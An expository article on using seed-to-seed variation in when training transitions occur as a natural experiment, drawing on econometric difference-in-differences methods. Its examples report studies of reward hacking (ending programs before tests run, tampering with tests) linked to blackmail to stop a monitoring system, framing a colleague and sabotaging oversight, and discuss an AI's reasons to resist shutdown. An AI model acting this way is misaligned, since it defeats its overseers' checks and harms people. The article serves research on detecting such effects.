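# Seed-to-seed variation in the timing of training phase transitions as a natural experiment

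## Separating the effect of a new capability from the effect of more training

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Much of what it learns comes gradually, but some abilities appear within a small part of training, after a long period in which the network does little better than guess. When researchers repeat a training run with the same data and settings but new random choices, the same ability may appear earlier or later. These chance differences in timing may help researchers find out whether a new ability changes the rest of a model's behaviour.

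A model that has just gained an ability has also just had more training, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. This matters in *Shallow Beliefs*, where Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Honest solutions failed these tests, but the model could still earn the reward by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran, which researchers call reward hacking. As the model began to hack, it also began to behave worse in situations unrelated to programming, including one where it could use blackmail to keep a new monitoring system from going into service and another where it could frame a human colleague for breaking securities rules.

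A rise in misconduct after a model starts hacking could come from the hacking or from the additional reinforcement learning that every later copy of the model has had. Reinforcement learning on broken problems might worsen a model's conduct even if it never finds the cheat. Jose and Stastny found that models that never learned to hack showed no such rise in misconduct, which is evidence against the additional training as the cause. They also trained control models on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed, but these models differ from hacking models in the rewards they receive as well as in what they have learned to do.

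A little notation makes the problem exact. Suppose that t steps of training, by themselves, bring some measure of bad behaviour to f(t), and that an ability which arrived s steps ago adds g(s) to it. (The two effects need not simply add up in reality, but this is the easiest case.) If the ability arrives at step T, a researcher who measures the behaviour at step t finds

- f(t), when t is before T;
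- f(t) + g(t − T), when t is T or later.

After T, each measurement gives one number for two unknowns, f(t) and g(t − T). Measuring more often does not help, because each new step adds two more unknowns. The researcher can extend the earlier trend of f past T, but that means guessing what training does in the period under dispute. A sudden jump at T is better evidence than a slow rise, because training alone seldom causes sudden changes. But something else may have happened at the same step, and an ability whose effects build up slowly produces no jump.

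### What a seed fixes

A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) uses a typical setup, in which seeds control the initial weights, the order of the training data, and sampling, which covers any other random draws during the run.

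The most useful public collection of models for this purpose is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It covers five sizes of a small language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), and adds nine new seeds at each size to the one that already existed. Within each size, only the seed varied, while code, data and settings stayed the same. The seed set the initial weights and the order of the data. Because the software shuffles documents before it packs them into sequences of fixed length, a different seed also cuts and joins the documents at different places, so the sequences themselves differ as well as their order.

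A seed does not fix every source of chance in a training run. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a machine that keeps eight digits adds 1 to 1,000,000,000 and then subtracts 1,000,000,000, it loses the 1 and gets 0. If it subtracts first and adds the 1 last, it gets 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that can vary, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the effect on reproducibility as well documented. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that this source of chance cannot be seeded in one widely used library. Researchers can only switch it off, which slowed the library by about 15%. With it switched off through strict settings, and with matching hardware, repeated runs of *eTracer* (2026) produced models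 identical to the last bit.

Training magnifies differences as small as a rounding error. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier twice, the second time with a single weight changed by the smallest amount the machine could represent. After three passes through the data, one copy had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%, but both ended at about 90%. A study of timing depends on this sort of difference between runs that end with similar results. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, kept all other randomness identical and found that a small change to as little as one weight reliably made two copies diverge when it came early in training, but not when it came later.

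The leftover randomness does little harm to this comparison because it is just another source of chance variation. But a researcher who reruns a seed to save more checkpoints around an interesting moment may find that it now comes earlier or later in training.

### Dating a transition

A *run* is one complete training of one model from one seed, and a *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at a given step. A *transition* is a change in ability or internal structure that takes up a small part of training. The *onset time* is the step at which a researcher dates a run's transition, using a stated rule. The *time since onset* is the current step minus the onset time, so it is negative before the transition. A *censored run* is one that has not made the transition when training stops, though it might have done so later. The term comes from medical statistics, where a study may end before some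 patients have fallen ill.

The rule for dating a transition matters because no single date is correct. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, use the first step at which a run's accuracy crosses a threshold slightly below the maximum. Someone who looked inside the network might pick an earlier step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that a network's behaviour and internal structure need not change at the same time or equally abruptly.

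The choice of measure can create a transition. Exact-match accuracy gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can jump while the probability the model assigns to the correct answer rises smoothly. Barez and colleagues conclude that this explains some reported jumps but not others, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and in internal representations. Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely a transition can be dated. Each run in *PolyPythias* has 154 checkpoints, close together at the start and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, so a change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 can't be dated more precisely than that.

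### Grokking, induction heads and out-of-distribution generalization

*Grokking* is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic results and tested them on the rest. Their best-known case is division modulo 97 (clock arithmetic with 97 hours), where the network trained on half of the table. It got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million for the other half, with very little sign of progress before step 100,000. (They had switched off a setting that speeds up generalization, to show how late it can come.) The delay makes the transition easy to date, and the networks are small enough to train many times on one graphics processor. The transition is less sudden than it looks. According to Barez and colleagues, the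 machinery that computes the right answer grows gradually during the long plateau, and accuracy jumps once that machinery outweighs what the network has memorized.

Transformers, the usual type of language model, contain many attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the induction head makes B more likely to come next. A head in an earlier layer marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head searches for the word marked A, which is B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window early on, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).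 In the same window, the models became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part.

The question of whether the heads caused the improvement is a smaller version of the problem with Llama. Olsson and colleagues warned that evidence of this kind is only correlational and "could be confounded". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* includes one check: no scheduled change in the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) or in the other training settings fell in the window. This rules out those scheduled changes as the cause, but not gradual changes that come with more training. Factors other than chance also affect when the heads emerge. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input's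 length.

*Out-of-distribution generalization* is correct behaviour on inputs unlike those in training. Grokking does not require it, since the hidden half of the table is a random half of the same table. Forming questions in English can require it. To turn "the dog is asleep" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause to the front. The two rules agree on simple sentences, but on "the dog that has barked is asleep" the first rule produces an ungrammatical question. If the training data contain only simple sentences, both rules fit them perfectly, and the model's score on similar sentences does not show which rule it has learned. Models trained from two seeds can then look alike throughout training and differ only on the unfamiliar sentences.

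### The natural experiment

In a *natural experiment*, a circumstance outside the researcher's control determines who gets the treatment, in a way that is unrelated to the outcome. The classic example is the London physician John Snow's study of cholera in 1854. Two companies piped water to the same districts of south London, often to neighbouring houses, and both had drawn it from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage. In 1852 the Lambeth company moved its intake upriver to cleaner water, but the Southwark and Vauxhall company had not yet done so when cholera broke out. Over the first seven weeks of the epidemic, Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth.

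Because Lambeth changed its water in 1852, before the other company did, Snow could compare houses supplied by the two companies in the same weeks. Comparing Lambeth's customers before and after 1852 would have mixed the effect of the new water with the effects of everything else that changed in those years, including the arrival of the epidemic.

The proposal for neural networks has the same form, with seeds in place of companies and the training step in place of the calendar. At a given step, all runs have had the same amount of training, but only some have made the transition. If a second run's onset comes after T, its measurements before that onset are f(t) alone. Subtracting them from the early run's measurements at the same steps leaves g(t − T), the contribution of the ability.

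In a hypothetical example, an early run makes its transition at step 2,000 and a late run at step 5,000. Both score 5 on a scale of misconduct at step 1,000, but at step 4,000 the early run scores 20 and the late run 8. A researcher with only the early run would see a 15-point rise and might attribute all of it to the new ability. The late run rose 3 points without it, which leaves 12 points to attribute to the ability. To isolate the effect of more training, the researcher can compare the runs at the same number of steps after their transitions. The early run at step 4,000 and the late run at step 7,000 are both 2,000 steps past their transitions, so a difference between them suggests an effect of the extra 3,000 steps of training.

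A single pair of runs is weak evidence, because runs differ for many reasons. The comparison requires a fair number of seeds, with onset times far enough apart that some runs have made the transition and others haven't at the same step. It also assumes *as-if random timing*, meaning that early and late runs would have behaved alike if they had made the transition at the same step.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) already compares two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini at the same training step. One learned to tamper with programming tests and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training, while the other hardly ever tried. Sabotage of oversight rose in the version that learned to tamper and fell in the other. Training length cannot explain this difference, but the version that rarely tried had a stricter grader, so the two also received different rewards. Two seeds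 of the same training recipe, compared at the same step, would also share a grader.

### The sharp left turn

Transitions matter to alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Barez and colleagues point out that if a dangerous ability can appear within a short stretch of training, tests on an earlier checkpoint offer little assurance about the finished model. A hypothesis known as the *sharp left turn* gives alignment researchers a more specific reason to care about transitions.

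In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that at some point an AI system's capabilities will begin to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but its alignment will not. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection gave apes hunger and a sex drive, which served reproduction well enough, but when their descendants became intelligent they invented contraception rather than pursuing reproduction for its own sake. Soares thinks capabilities will generalize further because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and act effectively, while nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its makers want. A capable system also has reasons to avoid being shut down, which work against any habit of accepting shutdown that it learned in training.

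Some people dispute the hypothesis and argue that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. Steven Byrnes presents their case in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, though he is mostly pessimistic himself, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise these systems.

Nobody can run the test on the systems Soares has in mind, but researchers can look for a small analogue. They might train a restraint into a model, continue training on something else until an ability jumps, and check whether the restraint survives. If it doesn't, the jump may be the cause, but later training can also erode what earlier training put in, so the restraint might have disappeared by that step anyway. Researchers can separate these explanations by checking runs with other seeds in which the ability has not yet jumped at the same step. If those runs have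 also lost the restraint, forgetting is enough to explain the failure. If they have kept it, the jump is the more likely cause. The precautions differ because a developer can counter forgetting with regular refresher training, whereas a failure that comes with the jump calls for close monitoring of the jump itself.

The test has to be one that a model could fail before the transition. Otherwise, a model without the ability may look well behaved only because it cannot misbehave in the way being tested, and comparing it with a model that has the ability would show only that the harm requires the skill. The blackmail scenario that Jose and Stastny used meets this condition, because a model can resort to blackmail without knowing how to cheat on a programming problem.

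## What a comparison of early and late runs assumes

Subtracting a late run from an early one isolates the effect of a transition only if the two runs would otherwise have behaved alike, and in practice no two runs do. A fuller model gives each run its own general level of bad behaviour. Write T_i for the onset time of run i. A researcher who measures the behaviour of that run at step t finds

- a_i + f(t) + noise, when t is before T_i;
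- a_i + f(t) + g(t − T_i) + noise, when t is T_i or later.

The *run effect* a_i is a constant that makes run i better or worse behaved than the average run throughout training. As before, f(t) is the effect of t steps of training alone, which we call the *drift*, and g is the effect the transition adds. The noise covers chance variation in the measurement. For example, a model that chooses blackmail in 12 of 100 test conversations might choose it in 9 of the next 100.

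Economists use nearly the same equation to study policies that start at different times in different places. Under *staggered adoption*, units start a treatment at different dates and then stay treated. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, give the example of American counties that adopted an improved emergency telephone service one after another.

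A single run cannot separate f from g. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018) makes the same point about policies, that among units that start treatment on the same date, nobody can tell a growing effect from a trend. Assuming smooth drift helps only if the effect is a sudden jump.

If the model is right, having several onset times solves the problem. Run effects may differ between early and late runs, but each run's effect is constant over training, so it cancels when we compare changes since an earlier step instead of levels.

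### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains many runs of one recipe and tests them for bad behaviour at steps 1,000 and 3,000. The numbers are invented.

| | Onset time | Bad behaviour at step 1,000 | Bad behaviour at step 3,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early runs | 2,000 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Late runs | 4,000 | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The early runs changed by 20 points. The late runs have not yet made the transition at step 3,000, so their 5-point change is drift. If the early runs would have drifted by the same amount, the transition accounts for the other 15 points. This is a *difference-in-differences* estimate. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed equally without the transition.

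Now suppose that the transition has no effect on behaviour, but the early runs happen to have initial weights that make a network quick to learn anything that earns reward. These networks gain the new ability sooner and also acquire bad habits sooner, but the ability does not cause the habits. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, the early runs drift by 20 points and the late runs by 5. The table is the same as before, so the estimate is still 15 points although the true effect is zero.

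More measurements help to distinguish these explanations. At step 5,000 the late runs are 1,000 steps past their own transition, just as the early runs were at step 3,000. If the transition adds 15 points within 1,000 steps and the drift continues at the same rate, the late runs should have reached 35%. If the hidden trait is the full explanation, they should be at about 20%. A rise to 35% would not be conclusive, though, because some other internal change might cause both the ability and the misconduct whenever it occurs.

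The researcher can also compare the two groups before step 2,000, when neither has made the transition. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs* (Egami and Yamauchi, 2022) explains how much this check can establish. Its main example is Vietnam, which abolished elected councils in about 12% of its communes in 2009. Public services were measured in 2006, 2008 and 2010, so a researcher can first compute a difference-in-differences between 2006 and 2008, when every commune still had its council. A result far from zero suggests that the two groups were already on different trends. A result near zero is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel after 2008, because nobody can observe how the affected communes would have fared if they had kept their councils.

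If the earlier trends do differ, the comparison can rest on a weaker assumption from Egami and Yamauchi, that the difference in pace would have stayed the same without the transition. In the invented example, the early runs might have worsened by 2 points more than the late runs over the first 1,000 steps. At that rate, the difference would grow by another 4 points between steps 1,000 and 3,000, leaving 11 of the 15 points to attribute to the transition.

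### The seed is random, but nobody assigns the onset time

In a randomized trial, a coin toss determines only whether a patient gets the drug, but a seed affects everything that happens later in the run, including both the onset time and the misconduct at every later step.

Choosing a random seed is more like human conception than a coin toss. A child inherits a random selection of its parents' genes, and those genes affect the age at which the child starts to talk. But the same genes may also affect memory, hearing and much else, so comparing early talkers with late talkers does not isolate the effect of talking early.

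If a researcher trains fifty random seeds on each of two recipes, any difference between the averages that is too large for chance comes from the recipes. Within a single recipe, however, the researcher doesn't assign the onset times, so treating them as good as random is a further assumption. Athey and Imbens prove that when units are interchangeable in advance, as seeds are, this assumption has no testable consequences by itself. It becomes testable once the researcher also assumes that a transition has no effect before its onset. Early and late runs should then look alike at steps before either has gone through the transition.

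*An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) distinguishes two ways to estimate an effect when dates differ. If nothing hidden affects both the date and the outcome, a researcher can compare outcome levels across units at the same time. If something hidden does affect both, the researcher has to assume parallel trends and compare changes within units. Comparing changes removes the effect of a trait that makes a run worse by a constant amount (a_i in the model), but not the effect of a trait that makes a run deteriorate faster, like the one in the invented example.

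A common remedy for this kind of problem is an *instrumental variable*, something that shifts the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. *Instrumental variable estimation of dynamic treatment effects on a duration outcome* (Beyhum, Centorrino and colleagues, 2022) uses one to study whether earlier therapy shortens medical leave for burnout. People in a worse state may get therapy sooner, so a direct comparison of early and late patients would be misleading. Beyhum and colleagues instead use a variable based on the patient's medical centre. It is related to the date of therapy, and they assume it is unrelated to the patient's underlying mental health.

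The seed is random and strongly affects the onset time, but it is not a valid instrument because it also affects misconduct by every other route. The standard procedure predicts each run's onset time from the instrument, then relates the outcome to the predicted times instead of the actual ones. This is meant to keep only the variation that doesn't bias the estimate. With one run per seed, however, the seed predicts the onset time perfectly, so the predicted times equal the actual times and the procedure returns the ordinary regression estimate with all its bias.

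If each seed were run several times, rounding differences would shift the onset slightly, so the seed would no longer predict the onset perfectly. But the seed would still affect misconduct in ways that don't involve the onset. A valid instrument has to change the onset without otherwise changing the run, which requires a deliberate intervention.

### Step, onset time and time since onset

A run's current step always equals its onset time plus its time since onset, so any two of these determine the third. Demographers face the same difficulty with age, year of birth and the current year.

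Suppose that bad behaviour depends on all three in a straight line. It changes by b points for every 1,000 steps of training, by c points for every 1,000 steps by which the onset comes later, and by d points for every 1,000 steps since the onset. Now add 1 to b and subtract 1 from both c and d. Every prediction stays the same, because the change amounts to

(step − onset time − time since onset) / 1,000 = 0.

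No number of runs can show which set of values is right.

This problem arises when we compare an early run at step 4,000 with a late run at step 7,000, both 2,000 steps past their transitions. The late run has had 3,000 more steps of training, but its transition also came 3,000 steps later. If it behaves worse, the extra training may be responsible, or seeds that delay the transition may also produce worse behaviour. If timing is as-if random, c is zero, because onset time is then unrelated to anything else about a run. Comparing runs with different onset times can then separate b from d.

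Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, show how the same problem arises in a standard regression with a separate term for each unit, each date and each distance in time from the treatment. In their example, one unit starts treatment at date 2 and another at date 4, and each unit's outcome equals the number of periods since its treatment began, with negative numbers beforehand. Two explanations fit these data perfectly. The treatment may do nothing, with both units following the same upward trend from different starting levels, or there may be no trend, with the treatment explaining every change, including those before it began.

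Statistical software may choose among equally good fits by dropping an arbitrary term from the regression. The estimated effects then include an arbitrary linear trend, which a researcher could easily mistake for a real pattern. Borusyak and colleagues note that in typical cases only the linear part of the effect is lost. A sudden jump at the onset can still be detected, since no combination of steady trends can produce one. A slow and steady worsening after the onset is much harder to attribute to it.

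### No effect before the onset

The tie in the regression also disappears if a treatment cannot have an effect before it starts, because the earlier measurements then reflect only the trend. Economists call this assumption *no anticipation*. It can fail when people learn of a treatment in advance. For example, unemployed workers who hear that a training course is coming may change how hard they look for a job.

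A network cannot anticipate its own transition, but the assumption can still fail if a researcher dates the transition too late. In grokking, for instance, accuracy jumps long after the mechanism behind it has begun to form. If the partly formed mechanism already affects behaviour, the late runs in the invented example show more than drift at step 3,000. If 2 of their 5 points come from the approaching transition, the true drift is 3 points and the true effect is 17, so the estimate of 15 is too low.

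If hidden progress starts at most 1,000 steps before the visible change, the usual fix is to date every onset 1,000 steps earlier. Borusyak and colleagues describe this as a simple redefinition, but it leaves fewer comparisons. The late runs would count as changed from step 3,000, so they could no longer serve as the unchanged group at that step.

Moving the dates back to account for hidden progress also works only if that progress lasts a limited time. If the mechanism starts to grow near the beginning of training in every run, and only grows faster in some runs than in others, the corrected dates no longer differ between runs. The comparison is then between fast and slow growth, which a single onset time doesn't describe well.

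### A lasting change, with unchanged runs left over

Staggered adoption also assumes that units stay treated once treatment starts. Where treatment can stop, Roth and Sant'Anna (2022), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, interpret the estimate as the effect of first being treated at a certain date, whatever happened afterwards. Some runs lose an ability after gaining it, and for them the estimate would mix time with the ability and time without it.

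The comparison works only until the last run makes its transition, because from that step on there is no untransitioned run against which to measure the drift. A regression will still produce an estimate, but partly by comparing runs that have just transitioned with runs that transitioned earlier. Borusyak and colleagues call these "forbidden comparisons" because they are valid only if the transition's effect is the same for all runs at all times.

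Their smallest example has two units and three dates. Unit A starts treatment at date 2 and unit B at date 3. The standard regression, which has one term for each unit, one for each date and a single term for the treatment, then estimates

(A's effect at date 2) + ½ (B's effect at date 3) − ½ (A's effect at date 3).

The minus sign comes from using A as a comparison for B at date 3, when A is already treated. Suppose the treatment adds 10 points at first and 30 points one period later. The estimate is 10 + 5 − 15 = 0, although the treatment made both units worse at every date. An ability that corrupts a model slowly would produce this pattern.

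Borusyak and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the run effects and the drift from untreated observations only, which for neural networks are the checkpoints from before each run's onset. The researcher uses these estimates to predict how each run would have behaved later without the transition, subtracts the prediction from the actual behaviour, and averages the differences.

In their survey *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2024), Arkhangelsky and Imbens also advise against routine use of the standard regression, though they think critics have somewhat exaggerated the problem of negative weights. They are more concerned that the newer methods still assume the unit effects and the drift are additive. They also consider parallel trends unlikely to hold for many units over a long period. For training runs, this is a reason to compare measurements from a short stretch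 around the onsets rather than extrapolate from the first checkpoint to the last.

The standard theory assumes that treating one unit does not affect the others. Training runs satisfy this assumption better than most subjects of economic research, because a transition in one run cannot change the weights of another, while a county's new policy may affect its neighbours.

### Sorting runs by whether they ever change

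Runs that never make the transition may be unusual from the start, so comparing them at the end of training with runs that did can mislead. For example, Jose and Stastny observed that models which never learned to hack showed no rise in misconduct, but whatever kept those models from finding the hack may also have kept their conduct steady. Runs that make the transition late are a better comparison group because they have at least shown that they can change.

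The shortcut also goes wrong when some runs last longer than others. Johansson and Lee (2016) describe the medical version in *On Nonparametric Identification of Treatment Effects in Duration Models*. A patient has to live long enough to receive a treatment, so treated patients live longer on average even if the treatment is useless. The same problem arises if a researcher stops every training run whose misconduct passes a safety limit. The stopped runs have had less time to reach the transition, so many of them end up in the group that never made the transition. That group then contains too many badly behaved runs, and the transition appears to improve behaviour.

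Sorting checkpoints instead of whole runs avoids putting a run's early history in the wrong group. Each run counts as unchanged at every step before its onset and as changed from then on.

Even so, a researcher can have good reason to leave out the runs that never change. Roth and Sant'Anna point out that random timing may be more believable among units that all receive the treatment eventually. They cite a study by Deshpande and Li of social security offices that closed at different times. Some characteristics of an area predicted whether its office would close, but among the offices that did close, none consistently predicted when. Similarly, a researcher might compare early runs only with late ones. Training then has to continue long enough for the late runs to change, or the researcher will discard censored runs that were about to make the transition.

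### What follows if the timing really is random

Athey and Imbens formalize as-if random timing by assuming that, given the list of onset dates, every way of assigning those dates to the units was equally likely. Suppose two of six runs change at step 2,000, two at step 4,000 and two never. There are 90 ways to assign these dates to the runs, and under this assumption each had a probability of 1/90. Athey and Imbens treat the units' possible outcomes as fixed, so only the assignment of dates is random.

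Under this assumption, and without assuming parallel trends, the difference between two groups' average outcomes at a given step is an unbiased estimate of the effect of changing the onset date. (An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the ways the dates could have fallen.) If runs with onset at step 2,000 average 30% misconduct at step 3,000 and runs with onset at step 4,000 average 15%, then moving the onset from step 4,000 to step 2,000 raises misconduct at step 3,000 by an estimated 15 percentage points.

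The standard difference-in-differences regression needs more than random onset dates. Athey and Imbens prove that, with random dates alone, it estimates a weighted average of the effects of moving the onset from one date to another. Some of these moves are of little interest, such as a move between two future dates. If we also assume no anticipation, the regression averages only the effects of having changed by the current step rather than never. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative, as in the example with units A and B.

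Two more assumptions make the regression return a single effect that is easy to interpret. The effect must not depend on how long ago the unit changed, and it must be the same at every date. Athey and Imbens consider the first assumption much stronger than the assumption of no anticipation. For a network, it rules out any effect that builds up after the onset, which is one of the main things a researcher would want to find.

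Drawing onset dates by lot makes them random, but no design can guarantee the assumptions about effects. Random seeds guarantee neither random dates nor those assumptions. Athey and Imbens also show that when dates are random, the usual calculation overstates the variance on average. No unit can be observed under two different onset dates, so the calculation omits a term that would lower the variance. Overstating the variance does not protect against bias from hidden traits, because a biased estimate can have a small variance.

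Roth and Sant'Anna ask how to get the most precise estimate when timing is random. Ordinary difference-in-differences subtracts the whole earlier gap between the groups from the later gap. They show that subtracting any fixed multiple of the earlier gap is also unbiased, since under random timing the earlier gap is zero on average. If the early runs had stood at 12% at step 1,000 instead of 10%, with everything else in the invented example unchanged, the estimate would be

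- 15 points with no correction for the earlier gap;
- 14 points after subtracting half of it;
- 13 points after subtracting all of it.

How much of the gap to subtract for the most precise estimate depends on how well a run's earlier behaviour predicts its later behaviour, which a researcher can estimate from the data. If a run's misconduct at step 1,000 is mostly noise, subtracting the whole gap only adds noise.

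The gain in precision can be large. Roth and Sant'Anna reanalysed a training programme for Chicago police officers that started at randomly chosen times. Their standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than those from an earlier method. They could rule out a fall in complaints of more than 13% of the level before the programme, while the earlier analysis could not rule out a fall of up to 33%.

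Chicago had a real lottery, which seeds do not provide. Subtracting the full gap removes any constant difference between early and late runs, even if their timing isn't random, while subtracting half the gap leaves half that difference in the estimate. A researcher who doubts that onset times are as good as random therefore has reason to subtract the full gap and accept the wider margin of error.

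Roth and Sant'Anna also describe a test that suits small collections of runs. The researcher reassigns the onset times among the runs and recomputes the estimate for many or all of the possible arrangements. With five early and five late runs, there are 252 arrangements. If the transition had no effect on any run and the timing was random, the estimate from the actual arrangement should not stand out from the others. An estimate that does stand out would show that something connected with the onset time matters, but that could be a hidden trait as easily as the transition.

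### When the outcome is also a dated event

Difference-in-differences suits outcomes that a researcher can measure again at every checkpoint, such as the share of test conversations in which a model chooses blackmail. Other outcomes happen only once in a run, such as the first blackmail attempt. A researcher might record the checkpoint at which each run first attempts blackmail and track the share of runs that have done so.

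Deaner and Ku (2026) show in *Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff* that parallel trends generally fail for such outcomes. Suppose that 80% of one group of job seekers and 60% of another have found work. The shares can only rise and cannot pass 100%, so the gap tends to close even without any policy. The gap would stay at 20 points only if those still unemployed in the first group found jobs at twice the rate of those in the second, and at three times the rate once the shares had reached 90% and 70%. Deaner and Ku recommend instead comparing *hazard rates*, the rates at which the event happens among those to whom it has not happened yet.

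Abbring and van den Berg use hazard rates to deal with hidden traits directly, in what economists call the *timing-of-events* approach. In *The Nonparametric Identification of Treatment Effects in Duration Models* (2003), they assume no anticipation but not random assignment. They set out the reasoning in more detail in *Dynamically Assigned Treatments* (2002), where the leading example is a person who is out of work and may receive training before finding a job. In the simplest case, the model has two rates:

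- the rate of starting training = time factor × observed traits × hidden trait P;
- the rate of finding a job = time factor × observed traits × hidden trait M, multiplied by a further factor once training has begun.

That further factor is the effect of the training. Each rate has its own time factor, and the hidden traits P and M may be correlated, so that people who are quick to start training are also quick to find jobs. As a result, people who start training on a given day are not typical of everyone still out of work, because most of those with a high P have already started.

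Abbring and van den Berg can still identify the effect of job training because a hidden trait acts from the first day, while training acts only once it has begun. They use the order and dates of events before any training to work out how the hidden traits are related. If people tend to find jobs soon after training, whenever it takes place, the training is the likely cause.

For neural networks, the corresponding evidence would be a first blackmail attempt soon after the transition, whether the transition happens at step 2,000 or step 4,000. A hidden trait that only makes some runs learn faster would bring both events forward, but it would not keep them close together. The weak point is the model's assumption that hidden traits are permanent. A network's internal structure changes throughout training, so a hidden cause might appear at step 2,000 in one run and step 4,000 in another, and trigger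 both the transition and the blackmail attempt.

Abbring and van den Berg need much weaker assumptions when they can observe several episodes with the same hidden traits, either from one person or from a group of people. Runs with the same initial weights but different data orders would share any hidden traits that lie in those weights. Comparing early and late runs within each such group would control for these traits, but not for those that come from the order of the data.

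The mathematical result of 2003 is in dispute. Johansson and Lee argue that its proof requires the waiting time for treatment to be independent of the outcome, which cannot be true if the treatment works. Abbring and van den Berg agree that the two are dependent, but reply that the first stage of the proof uses only events before treatment, which the treatment cannot have affected. Their reply is convincing on this point, because the formula behind Johansson and Lee's counterexample applies the rate after treatment to people whose outcome came before treatment. Johansson and Lee accept that a reviewer's corrected version would probably rescue the first stage, but maintain that selection then invalidates the second.

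### A precedent with model checkpoints

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied difference-in-differences to language model checkpoints to estimate how much a model memorizes of a text from training on it. A model may predict a text well because it has seen the text or because the text is easy, so they had to estimate how well the model would have predicted the text without seeing it.

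They used the Pythia models, which *PolyPythias* later extended with new seeds, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their units of comparison are texts rather than runs, the treatment is training on a text, and the outcome is the log-probability that the model assigns to that text. They sampled 14,300 texts from the training data and 2,000 from a validation set, which the models never trained on, and measured them at 96 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. For texts that the model trained on at a given point, they took the improvement since the previous checkpoint and subtracted the improvement on the validation texts over the same steps.

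The larger models memorized more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. On average, the effect of a text levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model had trained on it. By the end of the first pass through the data, many texts had no detectable effect, and the most recent ones had the strongest effects. Results for the 410-million-parameter model predicted those for the largest model well.

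These results show that the method can recover effects that grow and fade over the course of training, but the conditions were far more favourable than they are for transitions. A random shuffle determined when the model trained on each text, so the timing depended on neither the model nor the text's difficulty. The assumption of no anticipation is also easy to accept, because a model cannot memorize a text before seeing it in training, and Lesci and colleagues chose model versions trained on deduplicated data. Their estimates describe particular trained models, whereas a comparison across seeds describes the average behaviour of a training recipe. They also had thousands of texts from a single run, which would provide only one onset time for any given transition.

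## Grokking: how much onset times vary and what sets them

Early and late runs can only be compared if onset times differ. For grokking, published spreads range from a few per cent of the average onset time to more than half of it. The cause of the spread matters as much as its size. The assumption that timing is as-if random is easier to defend if chance events during training decide when a run groks. It is doubtful if something already present in a run's weights makes it grok early, because early and late runs then differ from the start.

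### Measured spreads

The *coefficient of variation* (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Onset times that average 2,000 steps with a standard deviation of 200 have a CV of 10%.

Hu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 from 40 random seeds, using 30% of the possible sums as training data. Some runs generalized thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) earlier than others. Hu and colleagues plot these times but do not give a standard deviation.

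In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a much smaller transformer, with 11,856 weights, on addition modulo 10. Over ten seeds, accuracy on unseen sums began rising sharply at epochs ranging from about 320 to 760. If onset times are normally distributed, that range implies a CV of about 25%. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seeds changed only which sums the network trained on and in what order.

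Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 from ten seeds. The average onset time was 1,840 steps with a standard deviation of 215, a CV of 12%. Nine of the ten runs spent the first 800 steps memorizing the training data. Counted from the end of memorization, the delay averaged 1,000 steps with a standard deviation of 186, a CV of 19%. All the recorded times are multiples of 200 steps, which suggests that the team checked accuracy every 200 steps, an interval about as large as both standard deviations.

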